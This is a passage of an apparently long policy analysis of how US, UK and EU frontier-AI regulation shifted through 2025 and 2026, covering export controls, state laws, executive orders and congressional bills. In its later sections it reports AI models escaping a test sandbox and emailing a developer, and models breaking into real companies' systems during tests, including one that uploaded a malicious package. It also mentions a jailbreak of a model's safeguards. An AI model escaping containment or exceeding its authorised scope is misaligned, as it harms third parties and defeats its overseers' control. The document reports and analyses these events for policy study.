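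R1 was something of a focusing event, and people in Washington used it to support what they already wanted. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported calls from lawmakers and companies for tighter controls on chip exports, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal standards, and was unsure whether the administration would keep to its hands-off approach. A lobbyist quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* expected the need to outpace foreign rivals to dominate the discussion from then on.

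David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, instead said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". In the post, which Quartz reported, he argued that the order had held back American companies without asking whether China would do the same. Trump had revoked the order before anyone in Washington was talking about R1, so Sacks was using a surprise about the speed of AI to defend a decision it could not have caused.

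When R1 made AI progress seem to accelerate in 2025, officials in Washington were thinking about a rival and focused on who would own such models, rather than on what the models might do, as governments had after a startling model in 2023. The most concrete federal restriction that followed was a roughly three-month halt, beginning in April, to sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export rules.

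### Paris and two new names

At the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "which was the title of this conference a few years ago" (CyberScoop, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarised the administration's aims as making American AI the world standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement on accessible AI, but the United States did not (The Washington Times, 2025), and neither did Britain.

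Three days later Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its press release, the government (DSIT, 2025) called the change a "reset" and linked it to a plan for economic growth published a few weeks earlier.

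Frontier risks remained a priority after the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and Kyle put biological weapons and cyberattacks first. The government did remove a set of present harms from the institute's work, including discrimination by algorithms. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes the statement that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, to be run with the Home Office, and closer links with defence and intelligence bodies. Fraud and child abuse stayed on its agenda because they are crimes.

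On 3 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies, and was also given the job of assessing foreign systems such as DeepSeek's. Both governments therefore kept the technical core of what they had built in 2023. Baumgartner and Jones would have expected the institutes to outlast the alarm that led to their creation, though they survived partly by dropping "safety" from their names.

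The EU also changed direction before GPT-5. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, described a deregulatory turn in which the European Commission had shelved a planned law on liability for AI harms. She attributed this turn to pressure from Washington, fear of dependence on foreign technology, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness. Draghi complained that technology was accelerating and Europe was missing out. The duties the EU had set for developers of general-purpose models survived and took effect five days before GPT-5 came out.

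### Congress refuses to silence the states

With Biden's order gone, the states were the most likely source of new rules on frontier models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, the moratorium's sponsors tied it to federal broadband money, and Ted Cruz, its main advocate, offered to shorten it to five years. The compromise collapsed when the Republican Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support, saying it would leave children, artists and others exposed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

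The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI regulation five weeks before GPT-5's release. The arguments that defeated it concerned present harms and the rights of states, so a senator could vote with the 99-member majority without a view on how fast AI was improving. But the vote left California and New York free to regulate frontier models, which mattered more for frontier risk than anything else Congress did that year.

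The AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered in January appeared on 23 July. Most of its more than 90 recommendations concern removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology, and one is that agencies consider a state's AI regulations when they award some federal money. The plan also recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, calls for research on how models work and how to control them, and would require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, a measure that was also in Biden's order.

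America's AI Action Plan came out two weeks before the launch of GPT-5 revived the belief that AI had stalled, so that belief can hardly have shaped it. Dean Ball, one of the plan's main drafters, did not believe AI had stalled after the launch either. He left the White House in August and wrote that frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 "are fooling themselves".

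### August 2025

GPT-5 came out on 7 August, to the disappointed reception described earlier. On 9 August, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The full post, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), makes a different argument from the plateau story, although many people took it as the moment when that story became American policy.

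Sacks argued against the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves all others behind and becomes a superintelligence. Instead, Sacks wrote, the top models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Five American companies were competing hard, open models offered 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost, and people still had to set the goals and check the results. Sacks was still positive about progress, writing that "None of this is to gainsay the progress." Below the post, the blog's host agreed with its argument but was also pleased with GPT-5, so one could agree with Sacks without considering the model a failure.

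Sacks's argument is reasonable evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025. It is much weaker evidence about whether one could happen later, since companies would also be leapfrogging one another in the years before a take-off. Sacks allowed that the situation could change. The larger gap is that his post deals with only some frontier risks. If many companies have similar models and cheap open versions follow close behind, no single company dominates, which reassured Sacks about concentrated power. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is then also available from more places, which should have worried anybody thinking about misuse.

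Sacks had made part of the argument in his 9 August post before GPT-5 came out. On 3 August, four days before the launch, he posted that fears of job losses were overhyped because AI models needed prompting and checking (ForkLog). He repeated the point on 9 August, again crediting the investor Balaji Srinivasan.

### What people in Washington believed

The best evidence that the plateau story spread in Washington comes from Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, who wrote that the question of what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure" had already spread widely there. Kasten himself did not think GPT-5 was a failure. According to a fuller version of his report in thezvi's *GPT-5*, many of the people asking him barely used AI. Some could not use a particular company's model at work, for regulatory reasons, and at home used only the one they had happened to start with.

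This is one advocate's report of conversations with acquaintances, and it describes what they were asking, not what any of them decided.

Transformer was more worried about what would come next. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published about a week after the launch, cited Sam Altman's 2023 statement to Congress that releasing better models step by step would give institutions time to adjust. The article said this had mostly worked, but that GPT-5 might have undone much of it. It predicted that policymakers would pick up the idea of a slowdown, that preparation for very powerful AI would seem less urgent, and that people like Sacks would have "a false sense of security".

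Events over the next four months gave it only limited support. In late September Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings, introduced a bill that would have required developers of advanced models to submit to federal testing, including for loss of control. Like their earlier proposals, it did not advance. Transformer had also reported that Cruz was preparing a bill to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, but he had been pursuing deregulation since before the summer. In Britain, the prime minister chose Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, as AI adviser the same week people in Washington were discussing GPT-5's failure.

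### Did the plateau story sell chips to China?

The dates rule out the most specific claim that the plateau story had changed policy. Obsolete wrote that Sacks's post was "followed shortly thereafter" by Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. If that were right, it would be the clearest case in these years of a belief about the pace of AI progress leading to a policy decision.

In July, NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. On 15 July Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers would become "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). The same day Sacks defended the sales as a way to take business from the Chinese company Huawei (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*). The House Select Committee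 on the CCP (2025) objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 July, arguing that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese chip makers could produce.

By August the government had only to issue the licences and settle the price. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that the licences came two days after Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump. RTHK's *Nvidia, AMD 'to pay 15pc China sales revenue to US'* (2025) dates the first licences to Friday 8 August, the day before Sacks's post, which puts the meeting on 6 August, the day before GPT-5's release. On Monday 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China.

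Officials gave commercial explanations. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and described haggling with Huang, who brought the government's share down from 20%. Lutnick had linked the sales to a trade agreement on rare-earth magnets, which China supplies, according to Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). Critics in both parties complained that Trump was selling national security for revenue. Transformer reported that the White House's technology staff had not vetted the revenue-sharing plan, so the plan is even less likely to have come from a new assessment of AI's progress.

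A weaker version of Obsolete's claim may be true. Obsolete quoted a think-tank researcher who told the Financial Times that the administration was working to spread American AI abroad, probably because it judged a sudden leap to AGI less likely than earlier officials had. Officials who expect a long contest for customers have much less reason to refuse to sell a rival useful chips than officials who expect AI to decide the balance of power within a few years. But the administration already expected a long contest well before August. thezvi pointed out that it had already made a deal to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates and had been talking about market share for months, so later events could not have caused its approach.

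We can't tell from the timing whether the plateau story influenced later decisions. Within days of the H20 announcement, Trump said he might allow sales of a downgraded version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. In December he agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The plateau story may have made these steps easier to defend, but Trump's stated reasons were again money and American jobs.

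### Two state laws that passed anyway

California enacted a frontier-risk law, SB 53, while AI progress seemed to be stalling, which suggests that the perceived plateau had not made such laws politically impossible. The legislature passed the bill in September 2025, about five weeks after GPT-5's release, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

When Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, he appointed a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two colleagues, to propose a better approach. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended openness about safety practices, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It also found that the evidence that models could contribute to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its draft in March. In July, Wiener added the group's main ideas to his new bill, which had begun in January as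 a modest measure on whistleblowers and public computing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The table compares the three measures, using the amended RAISE Act.

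| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers of models costing over $100 million and trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep a means of shutdown, undergo outside audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new model | Publish safety protocols and follow them |
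| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Penalties | A share of the model's training cost where serious harm resulted | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the AI companies it covers.

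Both laws passed mainly because they required less than SB 1047 would have. They let companies decide whether to release a model, and most of the firms they cover had already published safety policies voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before Newsom signed it, but others in the industry resisted. Transformer reported in August that the Consumer Technology Association had asked Newsom to oppose the bill, and that OpenAI had suggested that California treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as complying with state law. OpenAI was objecting to duplicate regulation. A claim that AI had stopped improving would have been well timed, but OpenAI could hardly make it while raising money on the promise of AGI.

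The failure of the federal moratorium also helped the state laws. Newsom had written in his 2024 veto message that inaction by Congress might justify a state law, and Hochul presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law while the federal government lagged.

These two laws fit the prediction that a policy window favours proposals prepared beforehand, and they fit it better than most 2023 measures did. Legislators had spent more than a year arguing about SB 1047, and they knew which parts were likely to provoke a veto. The laws are a poor fit for the prediction about pace, at least if public belief is what matters. The officials closest to the bills relied on an expert report that described growing capabilities, and there is no sign that the public mood in August changed their minds.

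### The order against state laws

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, but failed to put it into the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones, with exceptions for child safety and some other areas.

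Trump argued that 50 different sets of rules would cost the United States its lead over foreign rivals. He singled out Colorado's law as a harmful example, though it addresses discrimination by algorithms, which is a present harm. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order was at first mostly a threat. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

### A reason found afterwards

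The perceived plateau explains very little at the federal level, given the order of events. Trump had promised the revocation in 2023, and the replacement order, the Paris speech, the renaming of the US institute, the attempted moratorium, the Action Plan and the H20 reversal all came before GPT-5. According to the first prediction, official attention to frontier risk should have recovered in early 2025, when R1 and the new reasoning models made AI progress seem fast again, but in Washington it fell. The change of president explains this decline much better than any change in beliefs about the technology.

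Sacks defended the same deregulatory policy with three different arguments during 2025, so he probably did not derive it from any of them. In January he cited the strength of a Chinese model as proof that Trump was right to deregulate. In August he argued that the fears behind regulation had been proved wrong because no leading model had pulled away from the others. By November, Fortune (2025) reported, he was blaming public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by wealthy donors, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

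This does not prove that the plateau story had no effect. Federal interest in frontier risk was already so low by August 2025 that disappointment could hardly reduce it further, so the episode is a poor test of whether a plateau can close an open policy window. The story may have made people with no fixed view, such as Kasten's acquaintances, less willing to spend time on the subject, and there would be no record of a staff member deciding not to write a memo. It seems to have opened no policy window, may have helped slightly to keep one closed, and at most gave a talking point to officials who had already made up their minds.

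## What put frontier risk back on the agenda in 2026?

Frontier risk returned to the federal agenda in the spring of 2026 under President Trump, who had taken it off. In 2025, beliefs about AI had changed at about the same time as the administration, which made the effects of the two hard to separate. In 2026 Trump was still president and his party still controlled Congress, so a change of government cannot explain the return.

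Official policy that spring still favoured minimal regulation of AI. In a framework issued less than three months before June, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump officials were also pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. Yet by early May the White House was discussing having the government review powerful models before release.

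### A model its maker would not sell

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called a step change in AI's abilities, above all in cybersecurity, but it did not release the model to the public. Forrest (2026) explains in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that Anthropic withheld it because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider do things its makers never intended. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all browsers. The model could also combine minor weaknesses in different parts of a program to break in. In one test, Anthropic asked it to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and it escaped and emailed one of its developers to say so.

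Almost every bank, hospital and ministry depends on the same few operating systems and browsers, so one flaw can expose all of them. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to find and fix every flaw, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. If criminals or a hostile state got a model like this first, they could do serious damage before anyone caught up. Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected banking, software and communications companies through Project Glasswing so they could fix their systems early.

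The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen this group from roughly 50 companies to 120, mainly on security grounds. Platformer reports that the White House also doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power left to serve the government, which Anthropic denied. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products while the Pentagon was defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had applied the label after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others looked for ways around the ban.

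Withholding Mythos Preview did not keep the ability rare for long. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and Chinese companies were trying to catch up, so officials could no longer treat the problem as limited to one company's product.

### Was the turn already under way?

Platformer's one-word explanation for the administration's change of mind is "Mythos". But sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a security framework that the White House's cyber office had nearly finished, and one said the work had begun before Mythos set off a new panic.

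Under that fairly narrow framework, the Pentagon would have tested AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. A government that dislikes regulation can still inspect what it buys, so officials might well have finished this work even if no alarming model had appeared that year. The New York Times reported a more surprising plan at the same time, for a working group of officials and technology executives to consider reviewing all new models before they reached the market. Neither Axios nor Platformer reports that this idea predates Mythos, and the claim about the earlier work rests on one anonymous source.

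David Sacks's departure as AI adviser is another possible cause. He had mocked fears about AI more loudly than anyone else in the administration, and had recently left the post for a seat on an advisory council. His departure removed an obstacle, but it does not explain why officials turned to cybersecurity in particular, or why the cyber office called in technology companies to discuss Mythos specifically.

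Mythos seems most likely to have enlarged and sped up a modest existing plan. Much of what officials added was not new either. Axios points out that many of the ideas under discussion came from the Biden order that Trump had revoked. The United States also still had CAISI to do the testing. In Kingdon's terms, the solutions existed before this administration recognised a problem they could be attached to.

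### Four measures in six weeks

The government took four steps between early May and mid-June, and they placed very different demands on companies.

| Measure | Date | What it required | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Early May | The companies give CAISI early access to powerful models so that it can test them | Voluntary |
| Executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" | 2 June | Officials write benchmarks for "covered frontier models" and set up a 30-day review before release. Developers work with the government and chosen partners to protect critical infrastructure | Voluntary for companies |
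| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | 5 June | Agencies adopt AI faster for national security, rewrite their policies, and make sure no supplier can switch off or alter a system the military relies on | Binding on agencies, and on suppliers through their contracts |
| Commerce Department directive to Anthropic | 12 June | Anthropic suspends all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Binding |

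The June order was weaker than the one Biden had signed, because it only invited developers to take part in a review. Forrest notes that the benchmarks used to decide which models the order covers may never be made public, because the government will classify them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead", because officials had declined to make it binding.

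The memorandum of 5 June was meant mainly to speed up military use of AI rather than address frontier risk, and it set a tight timetable for updating documents such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Its clause on suppliers reflects the quarrel with Anthropic more than fear of what a model might do. Officials wanted to be sure that a company could not disable a system that soldiers depended on.

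A week later the government forced Anthropic to do almost exactly that to America's allies. On 9 June the company had released two successors to the preview model. Claude Mythos 5 went to trusted organisations, including about 150 new ones in 15 countries. Claude Fable 5 went to ordinary customers, with safeguards that passed dangerous requests to a less capable model. Just Security, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with the White House. The government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not readily tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everybody.

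Anthropic disputed the decision, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risk. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, called the move "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off allies that were using Mythos to repair critical systems. Both models were still unavailable at the end of June, but by the autumn Anthropic was again selling new models to the public.

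LawAI, a legal research group, objected that officials had apparently been caught by surprise, had used legally questionable powers not designed for AI, and had given the company no due process. It took no position on whether the directive was wise, but concluded that Congress should legislate as soon as possible. The directive thus became an argument for a proper regulator, including among people who doubted that Fable 5 was dangerous.

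Trump's officials needed to stop a model within days and, like Biden's lawyers in 2023, turned to an old legal power. Biden's reporting rule had at least followed months of discussion. Just Security adds that the tools Trump discarded in January 2025 were designed to reveal this sort of risk beforehand.

### Why a demonstration counted for more than a forecast

Trump's officials had heard warnings about advanced AI since taking office and dismissed them as hand-wringing or fearmongering. Forecasts are easy to dismiss because they depend on assumptions and the forecaster's judgment.

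A flaw in a web browser is harder to dispute than a forecast. An engineer can reproduce it, and the browser's maker has to repair it. Government specialists did not have to trust Anthropic, since the National Security Agency could run the model and see what it found. The forecasters' claims might have been equally true, but nobody in government could check them quickly.

Parts of the government were also already responsible for handling cyberattacks. The White House has a cyber office, the intelligence agencies have hackers, and both have budgets and staff for dealing with break-ins. The highway safety regulator had similarly taken on driverless cars, but no agency had equivalent responsibility for loss of control over AI.

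According to Axios, the White House was split between economic and technology advisers, who feared slowing down deployment, and national security officials, who feared a major AI-enabled attack. Mythos strengthened the security officials' case without requiring anyone to abandon the race with China. Officials could say they were guarding American networks from foreign hackers, and the same model was useful for defence. They could therefore support testing and still regard talk of extinction as nonsense.

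This limits what we can learn from the episode about beliefs about AI's general pace. Axios wrote that "breakneck advances" had forced even committed deregulators to accept exceptions, which is close to what the first prediction implies. But the advance that moved them was in one field, and the measures they took in May and June were mostly about that field. A surprising result in mathematics would have been equally good evidence that AI was speeding up, but it is hard to imagine the Commerce Department issuing a directive over it.

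### Models that attacked real companies

On 23 July, members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. The bill followed a hack that an OpenAI model had carried out autonomously, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Other companies then reported similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and continued their task. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google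 confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These were better focusing events, in Birkland's sense, than any earlier product launch, because each had a date, a cause and a victim that had never agreed to take part. They also made loss of control easier to describe. Until then, people warning about it had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and arguments about future systems. Now a legislator could say that a company had lost control of its model and that the model had attacked somebody.

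The incidents were only modest evidence of catastrophic risk. The models were carrying out hacking tasks that people had set, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A sceptic could reasonably call the incidents accidents caused by bad test design. But they did depend on growing capability, because a model that could not hack would have done no damage when someone left the connection open.

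Politicians cited both the incidents and the sense that AI was advancing quickly. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote on 13 September that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that the technology was advancing far faster than "we originally assumed". In the same post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he repeated the regret senators had voiced in 2023 that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves. The post doesn't show which of these three reasons for acting mattered most to him.

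### The FRONTIER Act

Work on Congress's main AI bill began before the hack that prompted the kill-switch proposal became a political issue. On 4 June, two days after Trump's order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it would have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and required large developers to write and follow risk management plans and report serious incidents. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years.

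Seven weeks later, on the same day as the kill-switch bill, they introduced a shorter and tougher successor, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives), to provide "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". The Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules, receive incident reports, and license the independent organisations that check developers' work. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

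The bill defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a planned test, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Biden's order three years earlier had mentioned deception only as something a dangerous model might be able to do, whereas the bill would require companies to report such deception when it happens.

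According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, duties would grow with the size of the developer. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to report on its models and on incidents. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A further tier covers the largest developers. The July bill added an emergency power for the government and narrowed the preemption of state rules from all rules on development to three specific functions.

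Obernolte justified the bill by saying that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that regulation had to keep pace without harming innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the window to get AI policy right "is closing".

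### September: the companies ask to slow down

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, if that became necessary. The office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. Under the bill, CAISI would track how far AI systems were developing their successors.

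In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk surged. The resignation added no technical evidence, but it was a personal sacrifice and gave reporters a person to write about, as Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google had in 2023.

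On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI improvement. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes its three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to bring authoritarian ones into the arrangement, "to the extent this is possible". Sam Altman backed the call. Amodei had asked in June for compulsory tests of each new model, and in September he asked for limits on how fast models improved.

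Four days later, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers as grounds for acting. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the signatories, they asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation of models before companies use them, even internally, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included campaigners on extinction risk as well as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which are better known for their work on products and children.

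Trump refused to slow down on AI in the same week that Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to restrain the AI race. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, considered their alliance perhaps the strangest part of a week in which Washington seemed to panic.

The refusal was consistent with what Trump had done in June. His officials had accepted that a particular model could be a security problem and had acted against one, but they did not see the pace of AI development itself as a problem. Trump had an obvious reason not to, since he believed that the United States was racing China. Pressure from two chief executives, a prominent populist on each side and a surge of public concern did not change their position.

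### Seven weeks before an election

Congress seemed close to acting in early September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, and that the draft would also override state AI laws.

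Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate but fails if one senator objects. The bill required a kill switch controlled by the companies, not the government. Kennedy told them that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new Congress.

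Time had run out, although the evidence had not weakened in those two days. In an election autumn, members leave Washington to campaign, so the Senate has few days for debate, and a complicated bill needs many. Both parties also had a reason to wait, because each hoped to have more seats in January. In the House, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have imposed transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on developers of advanced AI.

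Herweg distinguishes the agenda window from the decision window. The agenda window was more open in mid-September than at any time since 2023, but the decision window depends on the legislative calendar, which is fixed years in advance. If Coxon had resigned and Amodei had published in March, the same alarm would have had six months to influence Congress.

Preemption was the other obstacle. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by early October many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because it overrode state laws, and that a separate Senate proposal from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal. Democrats responded with rival proposals, partly because they feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the election. These ranged from Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for "constant oversight" to Sanders's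 bill to ban superintelligence. On the other side, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that compromise was impossible unless Cantwell got serious about preemption.

Acting as a policy entrepreneur, Anthropic also had a draft bill ready, but many safety advocates disliked it. After Politico published the text on 16 October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. He also argued that passing it could close a policy window that felt wide open at the time. A weak law can close a window by letting legislators feel that they have dealt with the problem.

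### The Superintelligence Force

The White House moved faster than Congress because it did not need votes. In the second week of October, about three weeks after Trump refused to slow down, it announced the Superintelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

The force's first job was to report on the technology's risks, but it soon began to influence how developers behave. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described it later that month as shaping the government's relationship with the companies. Campaigners also took proposals to it, including one to make developers disclose how far they use AI to build new models. In early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests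 that by then the administration was in effect requiring approval before a release.

The choice of an intelligence chief to lead the force suggests that the administration still saw frontier AI mainly as a national security matter. The choice also kept the work inside the executive branch, so a later president could abolish the force as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order, and companies would then be free to dismiss their auditors.

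### Three bills in December

By 4 December, members of Congress had three serious frontier bills to choose from. Trahan had published a revised FRONTIER Act. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The day before, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft open for comments.

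| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | No advanced model can be released without approval | Commerce secretary can block a release, and can halt a model in an emergency |
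| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | CAISI can set limits on growth in capability or on the resources used |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start date | Hashim and colleagues give none. The July version allowed 180 days for its main rules | Hashim and colleagues give none | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
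| Status on 5 December 2026 | Not law | Not law | Not law, and not yet introduced |

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR requires a company to wait for permission, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every model. FRONTIER lets a company go ahead unless officials step in, so a slow regulator would let dangerous models through. SAFE falls between them, because developers would have to meet government standards and evaluators would already be on the premises.

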